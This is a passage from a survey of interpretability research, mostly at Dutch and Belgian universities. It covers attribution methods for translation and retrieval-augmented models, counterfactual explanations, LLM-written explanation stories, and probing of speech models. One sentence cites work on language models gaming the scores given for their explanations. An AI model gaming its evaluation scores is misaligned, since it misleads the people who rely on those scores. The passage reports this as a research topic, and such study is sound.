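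*Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) put DecoderLens to practical use by taking Whisper's output from an earlier encoder layer. This improved recognition for five of seven languages with little training data. In Javanese, the character error rate fell from 41.3 to 36.1 percent. In Kyrgyz it fell from 138.2 to 100.5 percent, still too high for the output to be useful. The rate can exceed 100 percent because the model inserts extra text. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) uses the same idea under the name "Encoder Lens". But *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) found no usable text before the final encoder block in either of two other speech recognisers, so not all speech recognisers show the gradual progress seen in Whisper.

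Value Zeroing is also still in use. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that transcribes speech and then translates it, with access to both the recording and the transcript. The recording accounted for only about 2 percent of the contributions. A separate test supported this finding. When the researchers added errors to the transcript, the translations got worse almost as fast as in a system that had no access to the recording.

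Huang and Chan (2026) had less encouraging results with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They randomly chose input words to keep or remove, with higher-scoring words more likely to be chosen, and had every method keep the same number of words on average. When they kept the chosen words, Value Zeroing scored 0.495 on one model and 0.463 on the other (higher is better), compared with 0.493 and 0.461 for last-layer attention weights and 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. When they removed the chosen words, Value Zeroing did slightly worse than random scores on one of the models.

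Part of the reason may be that this test changes the input words, whereas Value Zeroing measures mixing inside each layer. But none of the methods in Huang and Chan's comparison was clearly best on both tests, and they generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words were chosen. Value Zeroing also needs many runs of the model, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. In 2020, researchers in Amsterdam had already proposed avoiding such computation by training a second network to predict which inputs a model can do without.

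## Attributing the outputs of translation and text-generation models, 2020 to 2026

The simplest way to find out which words a model relied on is to delete them one at a time, but this fails when two words each suffice for the answer. For example, a classifier might give the review "A brilliant, moving film" a 97 percent chance of being positive. Deleting either "brilliant" or "moving" lowers this only to 96 percent, because the other word is still there, so each word scores just 0.01. Deleting both lowers it to 50 percent, which shows that the classifier depended on them. The blank-out scores that researchers used to check attention-based tracing have the same weakness, so a method that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

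Deleting words in every combination would solve this, but a 25-word sentence has more than 33 million combinations. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, point out a second problem, which they call hindsight bias. For example, if a network reads a row of digits and decides whether there are more 8s than 1s, a search for the smallest input that gives the same answer will keep a single 8 and delete everything else. But the network must have used the other digits, because it needed to count them to be right nearly every time.

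### Learning what a model can do without

The Amsterdam group's method, DiffMask, replaces this search with a small second network, the interpreter. The interpreter reads the model's hidden states up to a certain layer and gives each input word x a gate z, which is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. DiffMask then replaces the words that go with a learned list of numbers b, since a list of zeros might carry some meaning for the model:

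x̂ = z × x + (1 − z) × b

The model runs again on the altered input. If y is its original output and ŷ the new one, the interpreter should

minimise the number of words with z ≠ 0, while keeping D(y, ŷ) ≤ m

D measures how much the two outputs differ, and m is the largest difference the researchers accept. In practice, training minimises a single quantity over the whole dataset:

(number of words kept) + λ × (D(y, ŷ) − m)

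The method raises λ when the outputs drift too far apart. A strict choice between 0 and 1 provides no useful gradient for training, so each gate's value is drawn at random during training. The value is often exactly 0 but can also fall between 0 and 1. A word's final score is the probability that its gate is not 0.

DiffMask removes words together, so it can't drop both "brilliant" and "moving" without changing the output. It also reduces hindsight bias, because the interpreter has to learn one rule for all examples. At a layer where the model has not yet counted the digits, the interpreter has no information that 8s are more common, so it can't keep one 8 and discard the rest.

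De Cao and colleagues tested this on the digit task, where they could work out the right attribution. Their network first compared each digit with the two it had to count, then passed the results to a GRU. The hidden states between these steps had only two entries, and a plot showed that the network had already separated the relevant digits from the others. The GRU therefore had to do the counting, and a faithful attribution should give equal weight to every relevant digit. The researchers measured each method's distance from this ideal on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Exact deletion search scored 0.27, as did integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real one. Two methods that add noise scored 0.24 and 0.18, and DiffMask scored 0.00.

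Nobody knows the correct attribution for real models, but the researchers could check that removing words left the results intact. A BERT model that rates the sentiment of film reviews scored 37.9 percent on the full text and 38.3 percent after DiffMask had removed 46.3 percent of the tokens. In a question-answering example, the passage named the hotels of two American football teams, and the question was where one team had practised. DiffMask could discard the irrelevant hotel only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers. Exact search kept little more than the answer and discarded the question, which is an implausible account of how the model found the answer.

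DiffMask's interpreter is a trained classifier, however, and so shares some of a probe's problems. It removed punctuation from the film reviews starting at the lowest layers, but it may have learned that full stops never change a review's sentiment, whether or not BERT does any computation on them. The method does guarantee that the model can make its prediction without the removed words, which a low attention weight cannot show.

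Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, extended the idea to graph networks, which pass messages along the links between items, such as names in a set of documents. Their method, GraphMask, predicts which links the network can do without. They tested it on a network that compared the number of links of two colours, and measured F1, which combines precision (the share of selected links that are right) and recall (the share of right links that are selected). GraphMask scored 99.4 percent, and exact search scored 28.6 percent. When the researchers fitted GraphMask to each example separately, its score fell to 41.2 percent, so most of its success came from learning one rule for all examples.

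### A score for every generated word

A translation model makes a new prediction for every word it generates, and the words already generated become part of the input for the next prediction. Attribution therefore produces a table of scores, with a row for every input word and a column for every output word, whereas a classifier makes only one prediction and needs one score per input word.

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) published *Inseq*, a software library that computes such tables with about a dozen methods based on gradients, attention weights or changes to the input. According to ILLC's *Tools and Tutorials*, it has more than 25,000 downloads.

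One of their examples is the sentence "The teacher loses her job". A model translated it into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", with a male teacher and "zijn" (his). These are some of the scores for "zijn":

| Word | Where it stands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "her" | English source | 0.21 |
| "verliest" (loses) | Dutch words already written | 0.18 |
| "leraar" (male teacher) | Dutch words already written | 0.13 |
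| "teacher" | English source | 0.03 |

The Dutch "leraar" contributed, but the English "teacher" hardly did. This may be because the model first chose a male noun and then made the pronoun match it, although "her" had the highest score of all. An attribution limited to the English sentence would not have revealed this possibility.

Inseq also supports contrastive attribution, which helps explain why a model generated one word rather than another by attributing the difference between their probabilities. Sarti and colleagues used it on a model that translates Turkish, whose pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", into English. Of 49 sentences of the form "O bir…" ("He or she is a…"), each with a different occupation, the model translated only five with "she". The difference in probability between "she" and "he" had a rank correlation of −0.44 with the share of women in each occupation in the United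 States. The attribution scores for the same difference correlated more weakly with that share. The score of the Turkish pronoun had a correlation of at most 0.23, and the score of the occupation had no significant correlation.

In *From Insights to Impact*, a summary of a Groningen dissertation on these tools, Sarti (2026) concludes that contrastive attribution can effectively identify biased translations. The Turkish results support this only weakly, because comparing the two probabilities worked better and requires no attribution.

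### Finding the words that depend on context

A table with a score for every pair of words soon becomes too large to read, and most of the output does not depend on the earlier text. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) therefore begin their method, PECoRe, by finding the output words that do depend on the earlier text.

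"Are they at the hotel?" can become "Sont-ils à l'hôtel ?" or, if "they" are all female, "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?". Suppose the previous sentence is "The girls left early" and the model writes "elles". PECoRe runs the model on the same translation with and without that sentence, and compares the two sets of probabilities at every word:

KL = Σ_w P(w with context) × ln [P(w with context) / P(w without context)]

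The sum runs over all words w that the model could write next. Say that after "Sont-" the model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| "elles" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "ils" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Then KL is 0.8 × ln 8 − 0.1 × ln 8, or about 1.46. For "hôtel", the two sets of probabilities would be nearly the same, so KL would be close to 0. PECoRe selects words whose KL is well above the sentence's average, by at least one standard deviation in most of the tests.

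The second step is to find the cause. With "Sont-" kept in place, PECoRe calculates how strongly a tiny change in the numbers for each context word would change the KL, and selects those with the largest effect. If the model works as a person would expect, "girls" should be among them.

The team tested this on 650 English sentences with French translations, in which people had marked the context-dependent words and the clues to them. They first trained existing translation models to use up to four preceding sentences. These are the results for the larger of two bilingual models:

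| Type of ambiguity | Right before this training | Right after it | Right only when given context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in subtitles | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| Pronouns in hand-written examples | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| Choice of word in hand-written examples | 31% | 38% | 10% |

The model therefore got a quarter of the subtitle pronouns right without needing the context, for instance because it tends to choose the masculine. Judging by the 83 percent alone would overestimate how well it uses earlier sentences.

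KL divergence found context-dependent words at least as well as the simpler measures. Gradients were the most robust method for finding the clues in the context, but the results varied a lot from sentence to sentence. The best single attention component lost the most accuracy when it used words that PECoRe had selected instead of words that people had marked.

Agreement with people measures how plausible an attribution is. When the two disagree, the model may have relied on an odd word, or the gradients may have pointed to the wrong one. PECoRe is more convincing as a way of finding errors in ordinary text. One model translated a rugby score of 26-00 as "26:00", an error few people would have thought to write a test for, and PECoRe traced the colon to "10:00" in the previous sentence, which gave the time of the first match. Another model used the French feminine plural "elles" for a king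 and a woman travelling together, apparently because the previous sentence mentioned "a mob of market women".

### Citing sources

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and users want to know which document a claim comes from. The easiest solution is to ask the model to cite its sources. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) tried this with two 7-billion-parameter models in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and 54.5 percent of one model's sentences and 62.4 percent of the other's had no citation. Another solution is to have a separate model find a document that supports the answer, but it can't determine whether the first model used that document.

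Their method, MIRAGE, applies PECoRe's two steps with the documents as context. It finds the words in the answer that depend on the documents, traces them back to words in the documents, and cites the documents that contain those words.

The Groningen and Amsterdam team first tested MIRAGE on 1,144 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, in which people had judged whether a document supported an answer. MIRAGE's results matched these judgments 83.4 percent of the time, and 86.7 percent after the researchers tuned one threshold on 142 other examples. A checking model with 11 billion parameters matched them 84.2 percent of the time on English translations, but only 68.0 percent on the original languages.

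The second test used longer English answers to everyday questions. Nobody had labelled these by hand, so the same checking model served as the judge (results in percent):

| Model | Citation method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Model cites its own sources | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | Model cites its own sources | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
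| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE is clearly better for Zephyr. For Llama 2, it finds more of the right sources but also cites more wrong ones. The judge is also questionable because it rewards citations that support the answer, while MIRAGE is designed to find documents that influenced the answer.

One of the paper's own examples shows how a model could draw on a document that does not support its claim. The document explained that people can stop an alarm by entering a code on a keypad, but Zephyr wrote that entering the code on the keypad prevents false alarms. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the document does not support the claim. But Zephyr may well have taken the keypad detail from that document and misstated the rest. If it did, a faithful method should have cited the document, and a reader who followed the citation would have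 found the mistake.

MIRAGE needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies keep closed. It also requires a lot of computation for large models and long documents, although researchers could replace its gradients with a less demanding method such as Value Zeroing.

### When methods disagree

All these tools depend on an attribution method, and the methods often disagree. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam studied this disagreement in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023). They applied six methods to a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

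Users normally see only the k highest-scoring words, and the choice of k affects how much the methods seem to agree. For every word that at least one method selects, Kamp and colleagues calculate the share of methods that select it, then average these shares. If one method picks "reading" and "paper" and another picks "reading" and "argue", the three words have shares of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the agreement is 0.67. Two methods with no words in common would still score 0.5, so the scores overstate agreement.

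The two methods that agreed most, LIME and a version of SHAP, both work by changing the input and observing the effect. Integrated gradients and a method that multiplies gradients by the input agreed least with the rest. For most pairs of methods, agreement rose with k. It must rise eventually, because all methods agree once they select the whole sentence.

Kamp and colleagues propose letting k, the number of words selected, vary. Their procedure selects a word if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours and above the sentence's average. It selected an average of 4.5 words for SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people had highlighted about four. Even summed over the comparisons between methods, agreement rose by at most 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, by at most 0.02 compared with a k of 4, and not at all compared with a k above 5. The procedure is useful when nobody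 knows how many words people would highlight, but it hardly resolves the disagreement between methods.

A later paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), examines whether explanation methods disagree because they favour different kinds of phrase. When presenting it, Kamp suggested that the methods may be less random than they seem. If each method has a consistent preference, users could take it into account. They would still not know which method is faithful, and even methods that agree may share the same error. InDeep researchers have raised similar doubts about attribution for audio.

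### Do highlights help translators?

When the Groningen part of InDeep began, Sarti and Bisazza (2022) promised in *InDeep × NMT* to test with professional translators whether their tools made the work more efficient and more enjoyable.

The main test was Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, a study with 42 professionals. Translators often correct a machine's output instead of starting from nothing, and the study examined whether it helps to highlight the words that are probably wrong. The central task had 24 translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. All corrected the same 64 documents, a mixture of medical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers divided them into four groups, with three people per language in each:

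- One group saw no highlights.
- One saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and marked the words whose probability varied most.
- One saw highlights from a separate model trained on errors that people had marked.
- One saw words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, as a best case.

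The highlights did not make any translator consistently faster, and differences between individual translators affected speed much more. Compared with their own speed on a later task without highlights, two thirds of the translators who had seen them were slower on the medical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on the social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, whereas they can fix a problem of style quickly.

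The highlights affected how much translators edited. Italian translators edited 5 percent of the text without highlights and 12 to 16 percent with them. Dutch translators edited less with highlights, 9 to 11 percent compared with 14 percent without. The researchers think cultural differences may play a part, but each group without highlights had only three people, so their personal habits could explain much of the contrast.

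To find out whether the highlights marked real problems or just prompted people to change something, the team compared them with edits by translators who had not seen them. These translators were still 1.8 to 6 times as likely to edit the highlighted text as the rest, compared with about 1.2 times for random highlights. So even the automatic highlights marked real problems fairly often.

Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors. That is at most two or three more corrections per person, but one missed negation in a medical text can matter a great deal. Among the automatic highlighting methods, only the one based on the model's own uncertainty marked all 13 errors in both languages.

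Most translators nevertheless felt that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Even in the best-case group, only one person said they made the work faster and easier. Better error detection alone is therefore unlikely to persuade translators to use the highlights. The result was disappointing given the project's original aims of efficiency and enjoyment, though catching serious errors arguably matters more than either.

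### Interpretability as a means to action

*From Insights to Actions*, by Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, describes the common criticism that interpretability research offers little that anyone can act on. Sarti's Groningen dissertation, *From Insights to Impact* (2025), is largely a response to this criticism. Sarti argues that researchers should follow a method from the inside of the model to the people who use it. Besides attribution and the translator studies, the dissertation covers ways of adjusting a model's hidden states so that it imitates a particular literary translator's style. This worked about as well as showing the model several examples of that translator's work.

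Titov, who sat on Sarti's dissertation committee, gave a talk called "Why Do Interpretability Research? From Frustration to Actionability" at the workshop before the defence in December 2025. Titov's recent work includes *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), on using attribution to keep models from gaming the scores they get for their explanations.

The fullest version of the argument comes from outside the Dutch groups, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that the field needs a standard of evaluation more than new methods, and proposes judging research by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability.

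Practical usefulness is a good standard for judging tools meant to help translators. In the highlighting study, translators found even the best highlights distracting, which a researcher measuring only accuracy would have missed. However, research on what can be learned from text alone is poorly served by this standard. The discovery of two units that store grammatical number in an LSTM is among the best-supported findings in the field, although it changed no decision outside research.

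The dissertation itself only partly meets the standard. Its evidence that users benefit comes from a study of highlights, in which the automatic highlights used uncertainty or a separate error detector. The translators never worked with PECoRe or MIRAGE, so nobody knows whether tracing a word back to its cause would help them more than a warning that it may be wrong.

Sarti has since turned to building tools for much larger models. In a talk in March, Sarti (2026) called it a pity that people who evaluate language models and people who interpret them now hardly talk to each other.

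## Counterfactual and written explanations at Antwerp and Ghent, 2014 to 2026

David Martens's group at the University of Antwerp studies counterfactual explanations, which describe a smallest change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. For a rejected loan applicant, the explanation might be "without your second loan, the bank would have accepted you". Applicants want to know what would have led to a different decision, and a list of a thousand attribution scores is of little use to them. Researchers need only run the model on altered inputs to find a counterfactual, so the approach works even on a classifier whose internals nobody can read.

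### Which words changed the decision

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, worked with data from a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content. Managers had to approve the classifier, other staff had to justify its decisions to customers, and developers had to correct its mistakes. All of them needed to know why particular pages had been classified as they were. A list of the words with the highest weights was little help, because explaining even half of the pages took more than 2,000 of the classifier's 73,730 words.

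Martens and Provost instead explain each page's classification by a set of its words. Removing the set must change the class, but removing only part of it must not.

Suppose the classifier blocks an online wine shop's entry page, which has the words "adult", "enter" and "welcome". Every page starts with a score of −1.0, these words add 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a score above 0 counts as adult content. The page scores −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.8.

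| Words removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | Blocked |
| "welcome" | 0.5 | Blocked |
| "enter" | 0.2 | Blocked |
| "adult" | −0.1 | Allowed |
| "enter" and "welcome" | −0.1 | Allowed |

Removing "adult" is enough to change the classification, but so is removing "enter" and "welcome" together. Both sets are valid explanations, although they share no words. The first is the smallest. "Welcome" also appeared in the real explanations, which puzzled the researchers until they realised that many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

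Trying every combination of words soon becomes impractical. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, tested this exhaustive search on a model that predicted people's gender from the films they had watched. For one person who had watched 34 films, the smallest explanation contained six of them, and finding it took almost two hours.

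Martens and Provost's search method, SEDC, takes a shortcut:

1. It removes each word by itself and records any word whose removal changes the class.
2. It takes the removal that lowered the score most and tries adding each of the other words to it.
3. It continues from whichever combination has lowered the score most so far, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found.

If the classifier only adds up weights, as in the example, the first explanation SEDC finds is always as small as possible, because SEDC removes the words with the largest contributions first. If removing the top three words does not change the class, removing any other three will not either. The first explanation may not be the smallest for classifiers in which the effect of one word depends on the others.

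With explanations limited to 30 words, SEDC explained 84 percent of the pages for a linear classifier, and the smallest explanation for each page averaged 15 words. SEDC took about three seconds to find the first explanation, compared with almost three minutes for a more complex classifier. Several pages that people had labelled harmless had explanations full of explicit words, so the labels were probably wrong. On one page that the classifier had wrongly allowed, it had treated "watch" and "bikini" as evidence of harmless content.

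### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

Martens's group later moved from web pages to records of behaviour, such as what people like on Facebook. According to the University of Antwerp, these data can have millions of features, each relevant to only a few people.

By then, LIME and SHAP had become popular ways of scoring features. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on randomly altered versions of one input. SHAP estimates each feature's average effect on the output across combinations of the other features. Neither indicates how many features a person needs to see. Ramon and colleagues turned both into counterfactual methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, by removing features from the top of the list until the decision changed. They compared these with SEDC on 13 datasets. The table gives the share of decisions for which each method found an explanation of at most 30 features:

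| Models | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of 13 datasets | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| Nonlinear, average of 13 datasets | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Nonlinear, Facebook data only | 70.3% | 92.7% | 89.7% |

SEDC has trouble with some nonlinear models because removing any single feature may leave the score unchanged. In a film review where "brilliant" and "moving" are each enough for a positive classification, for example, removing only one of them may have no effect. SEDC then picks a feature at random and may reach its 50-step limit before finding an explanation. LIME largely avoids this problem by removing many features at once.

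SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median time below one second on every dataset, but its slowest search took 212 seconds. LIME-C never took more than nine seconds. Ramon and colleagues recommend LIME-C as the most dependable of the three methods, which seems reasonable for anyone who needs an answer quickly, though a higher limit on the number of steps would have helped SEDC.

### Who chooses the explanation, and what it gives away

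When SEDC searched for several explanations per web page, it found 25 on average. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) connected counterfactual explanations with European data protection law. It suggests that a varied set of explanations can be more informative than the single closest one. For example, a loan applicant may be able to pay off a debt but can't become older.

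The company usually chooses which explanation to give, and it may choose the one that suits it. Suppose a bank would have approved an applicant's loan if either their income had been higher or their postcode different. If the bank mentions only the income, its explanation is true but hides possible discrimination. Goethals's 2024 Antwerp dissertation, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, analyses how and why companies might manipulate explanations this way. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites this work among its warnings.

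Goethals also uses counterfactuals to detect discrimination, by collecting the explanations of many decisions and checking how often they contain a protected attribute such as gender. Even if the model never receives that attribute, the explanations can reveal other attributes that act as proxies for it.

A company could avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read from the start, which is the approach at Leuven. Goethals compared readable and opaque models on 90 datasets. The readable models performed worse on 69 percent of them, but usually only slightly. So for many decisions, a company gains little by using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

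Counterfactuals can also reveal other people's data. Some methods look for a real person in the training data who resembles the applicant but got a better decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it accepted someone of the same age, postcode and profession who earns 3,000 euros a month. If the applicant has only one neighbour of that age and profession, the explanation reveals that neighbour's income. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack.

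Their remedy is to make the description vaguer, for instance by giving an age range, until it fits at least k people. A vaguer description may no longer be a valid explanation, so they also introduce "pureness", a measure of its validity. They found that making only the explanations vaguer gave better explanations than making the whole dataset vaguer. SEDC doesn't have this problem, because it only removes words from the document it is explaining.

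*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and Lautraite, 2026) shows that an attacker can find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data using only a set of counterfactuals, without access to the model. Keeping a model secret therefore does not fully protect the people in its training data if a company gives out counterfactual explanations.

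### Turning explanations into stories

A chart of SHAP values is hard to read without training. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues gave GPT-4 SHAP values, a description of the data and the prediction to be explained. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered the most important features and ended with a summary.

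The researchers also used GPT-4 to explain counterfactuals for misclassified photographs. In one case, a classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile but changed its answer when the researchers blurred a cloud. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch.

Members of the general public found the stories based on SHAP convincing in 93.2 percent of cases, and data scientists did in 77.8 percent. Only 38.9 percent of the data scientists felt the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 83.3 percent said they would probably use them for a general audience.

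How convincing an explanation is depends on its plausibility, and the survey about photographs shows that this is weak evidence of its accuracy. People judged GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4 percent of cases. The figure was still 66.8 percent when GPT-4 had not received the counterfactual and so had no information about what had misled the classifier.

A test of understanding is better evidence. Martens and colleagues asked 68 people about credit decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP chart:

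| Task | Right with story | Right with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the benefit, since the stories came with a summary and the charts did not. The second is more impressive because people had to apply what they had read. The differences on the last two tasks are not statistically significant, and people took about 11 percent longer with the stories.

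Five data scientists objected that the stories contain assumptions that may be wrong, and one described them as "postulating beyond the facts". One story in the paper wrongly states that a rejected loan applicant lives in their own house, when according to the data the applicant rents. Anyone can check a counterfactual by removing the words and running the model again, but a customer who receives only a story cannot check it this way.

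### Testing whether the stories are faithful

The Antwerp group tested this objection itself in *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). GPT-4o read each story and listed the features it mentioned, their order of importance, whether each raised or lowered the prediction, and any values given. A program then compared this list with the SHAP table the story was based on. The check rejected all 60 stories that the researchers had based on scrambled tables, and only one of 53 correct stories written by people.

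Four language models then wrote stories about football matches, students and loan applicants. With detailed instructions, the models gave the right direction for 96 to 99 percent of the features and the right rank for 82 to 93 percent. With brief instructions, the figures fell to 77 to 92 percent for direction and 64 to 80 percent for rank.

The researchers also reversed the order and direction of the features in the tables, so that scoring goals might lower a football team's chance of an award. A faithful story should match the reversed tables, but for 15 to 31 percent of the features, the story gave the original direction. In the student data, this happened most often with past failures, which the reversed tables could count in the student's favour.

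This is a serious weakness because people most need explanations when a model has learned something absurd. If a school's model did treat past failures as an advantage, a story that described them as a disadvantage would hide the fault from the people who could correct it.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tested whether perplexity could detect dubious background claims, such as a story's explanation of why goals would hurt a team. Perplexity is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. The perplexity of "Exercise is unhealthy" is almost three times that of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers manually edited 47 claims to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. Perplexity did not rise consistently for stories based on reversed tables, probably because the language models found reasons that sounded sensible.

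Even a perfect score would show only that a story matches its SHAP table, not that the table describes the model correctly. Other researchers have criticised SHAP on this point.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), from Antwerp, deals with how to measure whether an explanation works as a story. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines social disparities in explanations written by language models. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that the counterfactuals language models give for their own decisions are unreliable.

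### Letters and political leanings at Ghent

Researchers at Ghent have studied both the internal workings and the behaviour of language models. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin and colleagues (2018) investigated whether networks that read words letter by letter discover linguistic rules. A network that labels "aunts" as plural may rely on the final "s" or may have memorised the whole word, so researchers need to determine how much each letter contributed. The study draws on contextual decomposition, which Jumelet and colleagues later extended to separate a grammatical subject's influence from an LSTM's built-in defaults.

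Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, studied only what models write. They found that the moral assessments in models' answers differed by the region the models came from. The assessments also differed between Chinese models focused on an international public and those focused on a domestic one. The same model could give different assessments in different languages. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, according to the references in *Prompt Governance?* (2026).

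Researchers can do this kind of study on commercial models whose internals they can't inspect, and it measures what users read. But it can't show whether a model has one general political leaning or many separate habits that happen to favor the same side, which probes and interventions might be able to show.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect the worldview of its creators. Their comparison between regions can't establish this by itself, because models from different regions also differ in their training text, design and much else. Their comparison between languages is closer to an Antwerp counterfactual, because the model stays the same and only the language of the prompt changes. It gives stronger evidence about the effect of language, but it doesn't test the influence of the creators, who are the same in both cases.

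## What speech models know about language, 2020 to 2026

Researchers at Antwerp can find out which words changed a text model's decision by deleting words and running the model again. This method can't be applied directly to a recording, which is a long row of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound, with nothing to mark where one word stops and the next begins. From 2023, researchers in Tilburg, Amsterdam and Nijmegen adapted methods designed for text for use on speech models, and found that some worked much better than others.

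### How a network learns from recordings alone

Tilburg's early speech networks learned from spoken captions, each paired with a photograph. Wav2vec 2.0, which researchers at Facebook published in 2020, learns from recordings alone. This is called self-supervised learning because the training targets come from the recordings themselves.

The lowest layers of wav2vec 2.0 turn the sound into frames, one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. Training hides some of these frames from a transformer, which then has to pick the missing piece of sound out of a set that also contains wrong pieces. If c is the transformer's output at the hidden frame, q is the right piece and q′ stands for each candidate in turn, the error is

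−ln [exp(cos(c, q) / κ) / Σ exp(cos(c, q′) / κ)]

where κ is a small constant. Suppose that κ is 0.1 and there are three candidates. The right one has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with c, and the wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The network then gives the right piece a probability of 0.87, and training pushes it higher.

Knowledge of words and grammar can help a network predict hidden speech, although the task doesn't explicitly include either. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example sentence in which "of the book" separates the plural subject "authors" from the verb "are". If "are" is hidden, a network that has registered the plural can make a better guess. Researchers can later fine-tune the network on transcribed speech, so that it assigns a letter to each frame and merges repeated letters.

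Speech is harder to interpret than text, partly because each word spans many frames. In one set of French recordings, the average word lasted 369 milliseconds, or 19 frames. To find a word's frames, researchers run a program that matches a transcript to the sound, and any error in the match carries over into their results. Every frame also mixes what someone says with who is saying it. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes that identified the speaker from a single wav2vec 2.0 frame with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. They warn that these figures don't show which of the two shapes the frame more.

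ILLC says speech technology lags behind text and images in interpretability. Eight researchers from the three cities summarised the available methods in *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, a tutorial at the 2025 Interspeech conference in Rotterdam. They also mention an "upcoming survey" in their reading list, *awesome speech interpretability*.

### "Livre" or "livres"

In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same. A speech recogniser can only spell the word correctly by using another word in the sentence, such as "le" or "les". This makes French a good test case, because researchers know in advance which word the model should use.

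*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000 recordings in which five models correctly spelled both a homophone and the word that cues its spelling. In 720 of them the homophone was a noun after an article or similar word, and in most of the others it was a verb after a pronoun. The team adapted Value Zeroing by setting the values of all the cue's frames to zero and measuring how much the representations of the homophone's frames changed.

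Two of the models were wav2vec 2.0 models, which convert audio frames directly into letters. In one of them, XLSR-53, the cue contributed most in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. The same network with random weights showed no such peaks. A probe for singular and plural also improved sharply around layer 10.

The other three were versions of Whisper, in which an encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the text. In the version with 24 encoder layers, the encoder used the cue hardly more than a random network did, apart from a slight rise near the top layers. The decoder relied instead on the "les" it had just written. A probe on the decoder was almost perfect, but it was also very accurate when the decoder had random weights, because the written form "livres" already marks the plural.

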